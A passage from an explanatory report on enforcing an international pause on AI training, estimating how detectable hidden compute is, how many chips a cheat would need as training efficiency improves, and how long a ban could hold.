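| Running a hidden data centre with tens of thousands of chips | Fairly high, from its power use, purchases and staff |
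| Training on a few hundred hidden chips | Low without an informant |
| Developing better methods in a small team | Low without an informant |
| Training a small model on one computer | Close to zero |

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation at first. Someone who secretly trains a small model on one computer in 2027 is no threat, because the result will be far worse than models anyone can already buy. The violations that inspectors are likely to miss become dangerous only as methods improve. A rough calculation of how quickly that could happen takes Astra's training as 10<sup>27</sup> operations and estimates how many H100s, running at full speed for a year, could produce an equally good model. The lowest rate of progress, 1.5, represents a fairly effective research ban that slows progress to a little over a third of the threefold pace.

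| Time since the pause began | Efficiency improves 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 years | 9,400 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 5 years | 4,200 | 130 | 4 |
| 10 years | 550 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row is uncertain, because ten years at the threefold rate means a 59,000-fold improvement and nobody knows whether methods can improve that much. Astra is already in use, so matching it would not by itself be a disaster. If a dangerous system needed 100 times as much effective training as Astra, a cheat could build it within MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips after about 7 years at the sixfold rate, 11 at the threefold rate and 30 at the lowest rate. Hidden chips also wear out, and a cheat would struggle to replace them in a hardwired pause.

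If a government openly left the agreement, as North Korea left the nuclear treaty, other countries would know at once, but they would need enough time to respond before it succeeded. Under MIRI's draft, a large country could begin training on its own declared chips the day it expelled the inspectors. After several years of a hardwired pause, it would first have to make new training chips. Other countries could do little to force the United States or China to stop, so both plans rely on those two governments continuing to want a pause.

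If they do, existing methods and a reasonably thorough search for chips could probably sustain a ban for about five years, because a serious violation would still require thousands of chips unless efficiency improves unusually fast. Ten years is plausible if governments halt production of training chips and slow research into better training methods. A ban of several decades would depend mainly on knowing what a few thousand skilled people were working on, and the Soviet Union hid a larger programme for more than 15 years.
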